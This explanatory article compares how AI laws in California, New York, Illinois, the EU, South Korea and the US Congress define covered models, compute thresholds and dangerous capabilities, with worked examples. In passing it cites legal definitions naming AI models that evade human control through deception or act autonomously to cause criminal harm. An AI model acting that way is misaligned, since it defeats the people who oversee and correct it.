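# Terminology in AI law: "covered models", "hazardous capabilities", "high-risk" and "general-purpose" AI, and the problem of interoperability

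## What a legal definition does in an AI law, and what interoperability means

Legislators who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) choose a category of it, name and define that category, and attach duties to whatever falls inside. So far they have chosen different categories and different names. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and its governor vetoed, would have regulated "covered models", and early versions relied on the concept of "hazardous capabilities". The European Union's AI Act contains rules for "high-risk" systems and "general-purpose" models. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use still other terms. These differences come partly from disagreement about what to regulate and partly from using different words for much the same thing.

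A company that has trained a large language model and sells access to it in California, France and South Korea has to check different facts under each law. To learn whether California's current law, SB 53, applies, its lawyers need to know how much computation went into the training. In France, where the EU's AI Act applies, they need to know how wide a range of tasks the model can perform and, if the company also sells a finished product built on the model, what that product is for. In South Korea, they need to know whether anyone will use the model in a sensitive area listed in the country's AI Basic Act, such as health care. The lawyers can therefore infer little about how one law treats the model from how another does.

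### From a defined term to a penalty

A defined term fixes the scope of an AI law. Falling within that scope triggers duties, which an authority enforces with penalties. If a product falls outside the definition, those duties and penalties don't apply.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) shows how a legal definition determines which companies a law covers. The act requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting "catastrophic risks" from their most advanced models. They must also hire independent auditors to check their compliance, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier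 AI*. The definition of a large developer combines heavy use of computing power with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company with an identical model but $490 million in revenue would not need an audit.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, also uses numerical thresholds in its definitions to determine developers' duties, at three levels. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, every developer whose model exceeds a computing-power threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. A developer that also has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a published safety framework, a yearly audit and a place on a public register. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a licensed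 outside verifier with access to its unredacted records. Penalties for breaching these duties would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that vague terms can leave companies unsure whether a law covers them. These companies may do more than the law requires out of caution, or do too little by mistake and be punished for it. Vague terms also harm the public by weakening its protection and causing more litigation over what the law covers.

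### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

Nearly all these laws use the terms "model" and "system". An AI model is the very large set of numbers that training produces. An AI system is the model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window, a connection to a hospital's records, or the software of a car. One model can be part of thousands of systems. California's SB 53 deals with models. The EU's AI Act applies its "high-risk" category to systems and has a separate set of rules for models.

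Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and measures a machine's speed. American laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations, which would take a supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second about three years. The EU's corresponding figure is 10^25, a tenth as large.

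US laws place most duties on the developer, who makes the model. The EU uses "provider" for anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it bought. Even specialists use these words differently. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes deployers as those who bring AI inventions to the market. Many of those companies would be providers under the EU's definitions, so a reader who relied on the report's usage would look up the wrong duties for them in the AI Act.

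### Three ways to define what a law covers

Legislators have mostly decided which AI a law covers by the size of the model, the danger it poses, or how people use it.

The final text of SB 1047 defined a "covered model" by size, measured by training compute and training cost. "Hazardous capability" was defined by danger, as a model's ability to enable certain mass harms that would be much harder to cause without it. The EU defines "high-risk" mainly by use, based on a system's intended purpose or its role in a product that other safety laws already regulate. "General-purpose" does not fit well under size, danger or use, because it depends on the breadth of a model's abilities, and a model can be very broad without being dangerous. The EU then sorts general-purpose models, largely by size, to find those it treats as posing "systemic risk".

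Such mixtures are common. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above a compute threshold and models that could be expected to perform as well as those above it. Most newer American laws define which developers they cover by size, and what those developers must guard against by danger.

The choice affects how early a developer can tell whether a law applies. It can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can measure a dangerous ability only once there is a model to test, and the result depends on how good the tests are. The use of a model may be decided last, by a customer the developer has never met. The drawback of size is that it measures risk only indirectly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, compute is a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities are a proxy for risk. Each step loses some accuracy, and the loss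 grows as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute.

The three ways also cannot be converted into one another. No formula turns "more than 10^26 operations" into "used to screen job applicants". *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI rules in five jurisdictions, similarly distinguishes rules aimed at a technology from rules aimed at its applications. It places China and the United States in the technology group, finds that the EU, Canada and Brazil combine the two, and warns that such differences can strain cooperation between legal systems. For the United States, the study used an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Colorado's 2024 law defines "high-risk" systems by their use, so the United States as a whole is more mixed than the grouping suggests.

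### Who can change a definition

A statutory definition is part of an act passed by a legislature, while a regulatory definition is part of a rule that a government agency issues, usually under powers an act gave it. Agencies can update their definitions more easily because rulemaking has fewer stages at which opponents can block a change, and because agencies can build up technical expertise that legislatures usually lack. A statute has more democratic legitimacy than a rule and is harder to challenge in court. An agency can clarify a statutory definition or fill in its details but generally cannot override it.

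Drafters often outline a term in the statute and leave the numbers to an agency, so that the numbers can change without a new law. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds from 2027, but changing the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new law. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks as the technology changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Department of Commerce could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by rule. This would help if the thresholds came to cover too many harmless models, but not if a dangerous model needed less compute than the threshold, which is what critics of compute thresholds worry about most.

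In the United States, at least, there are limits on how easily agencies can update legal definitions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of AI could lose in court on either ground. Executive action is also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to define, and keep updating, the technical conditions under which developers had to report their models, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

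Definitions that agencies can change also make it harder to keep several laws consistent with each other. Two laws may use the same number today, but the numbers may later differ if an agency can change one and only a legislature can change the other.

### What interoperability means

Engineers call two devices interoperable when they can work together without being identical. Similarly, two legal regimes are interoperable to the extent that a classification, document or report made under one can be used under the other. For example, if a developer can meet its reporting duty in New York by submitting the incident report it made for California, the two regimes are interoperable on that point.

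Faveri and colleagues use the word more loosely. They define regulatory interoperability as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules" and treat harmonization as effectively the same concept. They want more of it in order to ease trade, lower the barriers for new companies, and stop firms that operate across borders from shopping for the most lenient regulator. Those are reasonable aims, but the looser definition blurs the difference between having similar rules and accepting each other's filings, which companies quickly notice. Even if two states passed identical laws, a company might still have to file separately with each, in different formats. If the states agreed to accept each other's paperwork, they would spare the company that extra work, even if their laws were quite different.

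American state AI laws can use similar terms and still impose different duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. That is largely right about their vocabulary, but the other two states have no equivalent of the Illinois audit, so a developer that has met every duty in California still has work to do in Illinois. Better wording would not close this gap, because it comes from a policy choice by Illinois's legislators.

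Mutual recognition and federal preemption are easy to confuse with interoperability. Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts approvals that the other has granted under its own rules, much as a country may let visitors drive on a foreign licence without checking how the foreign driving test works. This is one route to interoperability, but a demanding one, because each side has to trust the other's standards as well as its documents. Under federal preemption, a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, so there are no longer several state regimes to connect, but Congress cannot preempt the law of the EU or South Korea. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California,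 New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of statute the clause targets. State rules on how deployers and users apply AI would survive, so the boundary of preemption would follow the difference between regulating a model and regulating a use.

### Where the laws stand

Several of these measures have changed since they first drew attention, most clearly New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article entirely, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 often concern a text that never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the full sequence of dates. When Faveri and colleagues finished their research in October 2025, a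 task force was also completing work on changes to Colorado's law.

| Measure | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Covered model (size); critical harm (danger) | Vetoed in September 2024; never in force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model (size); catastrophic risk (danger) | Signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model (size) | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
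| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model (size); catastrophic risk (danger) | Signed in July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system (use); general-purpose model (breadth) | In force since August 2024; duties begin in stages |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | High-risk system (use) | Signed in 2024; changes in preparation as of October 2025 |
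| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-impact AI (use) | Promulgated in January 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Frontier model (size); catastrophic risk (danger) | Bill introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee as of September 2026 |

The last row is the least certain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties but no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

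## Definitions by size: "covered model", "frontier model" and the EU's systemic-risk threshold

The simplest definition by size covers every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Executive Order 14110 used such a definition in 2023. Lawmakers in California, the EU and South Korea have since set their own compute thresholds, mostly with further conditions about performance, cost, revenue or risk. Because of those conditions, two laws with the same threshold can cover different models.

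### The American tests

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the executive order's two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad one described models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could not easily tell whether its model fitted that description, so the reporting duties relied on the interim threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. As of 2024, the most capable models had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so the general threshold would cover only the next generation.

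The May 2024 version of SB 1047 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations alongside a performance test, and a model was covered if it met either one. A model met the performance test if it was trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, this test would have brought in smaller models.

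The performance test would also have been hard to apply. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to estimate how well a 2024 model of that size would have performed, because none was publicly known.

Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and has no performance test. The cost includes computing but not salaries or data. The developer reasonably assesses it from average cloud prices at the start of training, ignoring any discount it gets on its own machines.

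In May the second condition was a performance test, which could only add models to those above the compute threshold. Because the final text replaced "or" with "and", its cost test could only remove models from that group. At first it would have removed none, because training above 10^26 operations still cost more than $100 million in 2024. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have started to matter once a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations. Beyond that point, the effective threshold would have been 100 million times the number of operations a dollar bought. At 3.3×10^18 operations per dollar, for example, a developer could have used up to 3.3×10^26 operations without the bill applying.

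The final text also covered some fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on additional data, for example to make them better at medical questions. A fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if the starting model was itself a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3×10^25 operations, the result counted as a "covered model derivative". Read literally, a copy of a covered model that someone fine-tuned for $1 million met neither definition, unless it qualified on another ground, such as being combined with other software. This gap matters because cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

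California's legislators returned to a simpler test in SB 53. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. Revenue therefore determines how much a developer must do under SB 53, whereas a low training cost would have exempted a model from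 SB 1047 altogether. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act have also combined compute with revenue.

In SB 53's findings, the California legislature warns that models these thresholds could miss, either from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

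### The European and South Korean tests

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but the provider can contest that presumption.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because in the Commission's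 view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that need continued management. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

This exception becomes more important over time because the Commission does not treat "most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. The standard rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission amends it. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations would have been among the most advanced in 2023, but a provider that trained one today could plausibly argue that it is far behind.

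The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The EU can therefore correct the classification of a model that was wrongly left out or wrongly included. None of the American tests has an equivalent procedure for individual models.

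South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes extra safety duties on AI systems above a threshold of cumulative training compute, which it leaves to a presidential decree to set. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A system must meet all of these conditions, so the additions can only reduce the number of systems covered, as with the cost test in SB 1047's final text. But a regulator must use more judgement to apply them.

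### Which operations count

Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count operations from different stages of development. Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of data. They then fine-tune it and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They may also use another model to generate training data, or use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

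Neither the executive order's interim test nor SB 1047's definition specified which of these steps to include. SB 53 requires a developer to add up the computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The act has no specific rule for distillation or synthetic data.

Under the Commission's more detailed guidelines, a provider should generally count toward the 10^25 threshold all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with the exceptions below.

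| Include in the EU total | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model |
| Generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples later thrown away | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation |
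| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

The distillation rule is probably the most important exception. Suppose a company spends 2×10^26 operations on a large model and then distils it into a small one, using 5×10^24 operations to generate the private training data and train the small model. Only the 5×10^24 operations count towards the small model's total, so it stays below the EU threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model trained with twenty times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model, but would first have to become aware of it.

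Providers can estimate the total in two ways. The first uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40% of their peak, carry out about 4×10^25 operations. The second works for many large language models and uses the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *C* is the total, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2×10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold.

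The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8×10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold.

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on the same new data takes more operations than training a small one.

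If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with a legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, the figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a firm limit, but the guidelines call it only an indicative criterion. The guidelines are also not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

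### Three models under six tests

Three imaginary models show how much the differences matter. All are general-purpose language models available in every jurisdiction concerned.

- Model A took 4×10^25 operations to train. Its maker has annual revenue of $2 billion.
- Model B took 2×10^26 operations and cost $60 million. Its maker has annual revenue of $200 million.
- Model C is a version of B that another company fine-tuned, using 4×10^25 operations at a cost of $12 million.

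| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (revoked) | Not covered | Covered | Open |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Open: depends on expected performance | Covered | Open |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, in the lower tier | Open |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Covered unless the provider rebuts the presumption | New duties for the modifier unlikely if it knows B's compute; likely if it can't know or estimate it |
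| South Korea | Not covered | Meets the compute condition; the rest is open | Open |

Model A's maker is the richest company in the example, but SB 53 doesn't apply to it because A is below the compute threshold. The $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed that threshold. Under the May 2024 version of SB 1047, A's status would depend on progress in training methods. A was trained with 4×10^25 operations, so to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, its training would have to be 2.5 times as efficient. A developer training A in 2026 would probably have achieved that.

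Model B has twice the compute that SB 1047's final text required, but the bill doesn't cover it because it cost $60 million and the threshold is more than $100 million. SB 53 does cover it, so its maker must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. With revenue of $200 million, the maker doesn't have to publish a risk framework. If a parent company with revenue of $400 million bought the maker, their combined revenue would exceed $500 million and the maker would move into the upper tier the following year, even though the model hadn't changed.

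SB 1047's final text would not have covered model C, although its fine-tuning met both numerical conditions by using more than 3×10^25 operations and costing more than $10 million. Those conditions apply only to fine-tunes of a covered model, and B is not one. Combining the two companies' spending doesn't change the result, since the total is only $72 million. If B had cost $110 million, the bill would have covered both B and C.

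C's status under SB 53 is less certain. A model's total includes the original training run and the later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If the original run counts even when a different company did it, C's total is 2.4×10^26 operations and C is a frontier model. However, the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and C's maker has used only 4×10^25 operations itself, so the more natural reading is that it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the act. But that definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run, so a regulator could argue the opposite. The executive order's interim test and the May version of SB 1047 are similarly unclear, because they don't specify whether a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the original.

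In the EU, the result for C depends on whether its maker can know or estimate B's compute. If it can, the limit is a third of that compute, or about 6.7×10^25 operations. C's maker used 4×10^25, so the indicator points against treating it as a new provider. Otherwise, the limit would drop to 3.3×10^24, and the fine-tune would have used about twelve times that. The company would then take on the duties for a systemic-risk model, including notifying the Commission.

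Even a reasonable estimate could produce the wrong answer. C's maker would conclude that it had crossed the one-third line if it estimated B's compute at less than 1.2×10^26, which is 40% below the true figure. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The one-third rule works well only if original developers tell their customers how much compute they used.

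### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate because their developers published too little information. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out.

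That list is well over a year old, and developers have released many larger models since. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately, so regulators could have to consider many more products.

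The EU has felt this pressure first because its threshold is lower. By mid-2025, France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to Luca Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

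Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would match the American one, and model A would leave the systemic-risk tier unless the Commission designated it. The EU and American rules would still differ on distillation and on who is responsible for a fine-tuned model.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Critics have several reasons to think compute is becoming a weaker proxy for risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists gains in efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. Some newer models also improve their answers by doing more computation during use, which none of the six tests counts. Epoch AI left such "reasoning" models out of its benchmark-based estimates because their scores may no longer show how much training compute they used.

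A threshold can also give developers that want to avoid the duties a reason to stop just below it, or to choose methods that the counting rules leave out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people are judged by it.

The United States has already had trouble with a threshold of this kind. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a "supercomputer" by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. As the Institute for Law & AI's paper recounts, ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure no longer separated the computers that mattered from the rest, which raising the limit couldn't fix, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

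Another objection is that the EU relies on one number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and as a departure from the AI Act's original approach, which defined AI systems by their context without favouring any technology. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed the number of users as a further indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would help to identify models that influence society because they are popular. It would be much less useful for identifying a model that could help a handful of people build a weapon, and no one can count users until a model is released.

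The main reply to these criticisms is that developers can estimate compute in advance. Large training runs need planning and a reserved supply of chips, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to notify the Commission then if the model will cross the threshold. The law can therefore impose duties that would be useless if they came later. SB 1047, for instance, would have required developers, before they started training a covered model, to protect it against theft and to be able to shut it down. A definition based on "hazardous capability" couldn't have triggered those duties in time.

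This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must take precautions early and whose models regulators should examine. It is a weaker argument for using compute alone to decide which finished models are dangerous, since developers can test those directly. Knowing the compute early is also less useful when a company later adds a lot of unplanned reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

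Compute is also easier for a developer to measure than for anyone else to check. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes it as a metric that can be "readily measured, monitored, and verified", which is true for a company with access to its own training records. Epoch AI, working from outside, has no figure for eight of its 33 models, and many of its other estimates are too imprecise to settle a close case. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider in its yearly reviews whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, as well as how early and how easily the developer can tell.

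On paper, the EU's combination of a compute threshold, a right of rebuttal and a power of designation answers the criticisms best. A provider can show that a large model is behind the frontier, and the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. But both procedures need officials who can assess models individually. LexisNexis describes the Commission as under-resourced for this work, and the work will increase as more models cross the 10^25 threshold.

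## Definitions by danger: "hazardous capability", "critical harm", "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk"

Compute thresholds identify models that may be dangerous, but legislators have needed other terms to describe the danger. Under early versions of SB 1047, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model had no "hazardous capability". The later terms, "critical harm", "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk", mostly describe what a developer must guard against once a law covers its model.

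### Ability, risk and harm

People may call a model dangerous because of what it can do, such as explain how to make a nerve agent. They may also mean that harm is likely, which depends on who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and whether anyone wants to make a nerve agent. Or they may mean that the model has already caused harm. A weaker model that millions of people can use without safeguards may pose more risk than a very capable one that never leaves a secure laboratory.

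| Term | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capability | SB 1047, until June 2024 | Ability |
| Dual-use foundation model | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Ability at tasks that pose a serious risk |
| High-impact capabilities | EU AI Act | Ability compared with the best models |
| Critical harm | SB 1047, final text | Harm |
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 53 | Risk of harm above a fixed size |
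| Systemic risk | EU AI Act | Risk of harm, with no fixed size |

The executive order's broad definition of a dual-use foundation model depended on whether a model performed well at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts build weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because the definition attached the risk to the task, a developer only had to measure how well its model performed. Safeguards didn't take a model outside the definition.

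Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" only by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could therefore qualify by being excellent at mathematics and translation, even if none of its capabilities were dangerous.

### How "hazardous capability" worked

In the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature published on 8 April 2024, a covered model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of these harms:

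- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety and security that were about as severe.

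The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A model that only repeated a chemistry textbook would not have met this condition. The baseline was a world without any covered models, so a developer could not have argued that a competitor's covered model already gave the same help.

An ability counted even if outside experts could demonstrate it only by training the model further, connecting it to other software or removing its safeguards. A developer therefore could not rely on a model's refusal to answer if an expert could train it to answer.

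This rule's weakness was that it set no limit on the extra training. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether training a model for ten times as long would count as a modification. If so, a developer could rarely rule out a hazardous capability, because enough further training might give almost any large model such a capability. The post suggests counting only modifications that add less than 25% to the model's compute and cost.

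The definition mattered because of a procedure called the "positive safety determination", by which a developer concluded that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The procedure had up to four steps:

1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could already reach that conclusion. It could if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable overall, than a model that had a determination or a smaller model that was plainly harmless.
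2. If it could not, it could still train the model, but it first needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol with specific tests. It could not start while there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms.
3. After training, it tested the model. If the results ruled out a hazardous capability, it could make the determination then, and most of the duties ended.
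4. If they did not, the developer needed safeguards against misuse before release, and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

A developer that made its determination before training certified it under penalty of perjury. If the developer made an honest mistake, it could avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until the developer met the other duties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination would still have had those duties.

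The bill used "hazardous capability" only to decide which covered models could be exempt. A small model that was not covered therefore remained outside the bill, even if it could help to build a weapon.

### Why SB 1047 changed from capability to harm

| Text, 2024 | Main change to the danger test |
|---|---|
| 16 April | "Limited duty exemption" replaces "positive safety determination", and considering one before training becomes optional |
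| 5 June | The developer must give "reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability, instead of reasonably excluding the possibility |
| 20 June | The exemption and "hazardous capability" go; "critical harm" becomes the central term |
| 19 August | A model must cause or "materially enable" the harm; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" |

In its April text, the California Legislature replaced "positive safety determination" with a more accurate term. The original term sounded like official approval, but developers made the determination themselves, and it relieved them of duties. In June, the Legislature also made the standard easier to meet by specifying that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

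The April text compared the model with a world without covered models, but a less visible amendment on 5 June added exempt models to that world. Suppose each new model made a biological attack slightly easier than the last exempt model did. Each could qualify for an exemption and then become part of the comparison for the next one. After many steps, an exempt model could be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. Developers had to allow a margin for safety, which might have interrupted the sequence, but the text did not guarantee that it would.

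Two weeks later, the bill no longer contained the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives several reasons. The first came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill since at least April, when CalChamber (2024) called its requirements "confusing and infeasible". The Chamber said developers faced a "catch-22" because they had to train a model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train it until they knew.

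The bill's text does not support that description. A developer without an exemption could train its model if it took the precautions in step 2, and could claim the exemption after testing. The objection had some merit as a criticism of the ban on training while an unreasonable risk remained, because a developer would have had to judge that risk before the model existed. Removing the exemption did not solve that problem, which came from the ban.

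The committee's second and stronger reason was that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them from every duty made little sense. The committee wanted all developers of covered models to carry out at least a basic risk assessment.

The analysis also criticised the wording. "Critical harm" meant any harm listed in the definition of "hazardous capability", so the bill had two terms for one list. The comparison with a world without the model could also exclude too much. The committee gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's maker could have used a knife. The example is weak because the relevant category required an AI model to act autonomously, and a person with a knife would not have caused that kind of harm. Still, the sponsors had meant the comparison to deal with information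 that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee replaced it with an exclusion limited to information.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted the removal of the exemption at the hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee approved the amended bill 8–0, and the new text followed on 20 June, according to Plural's legislative record.

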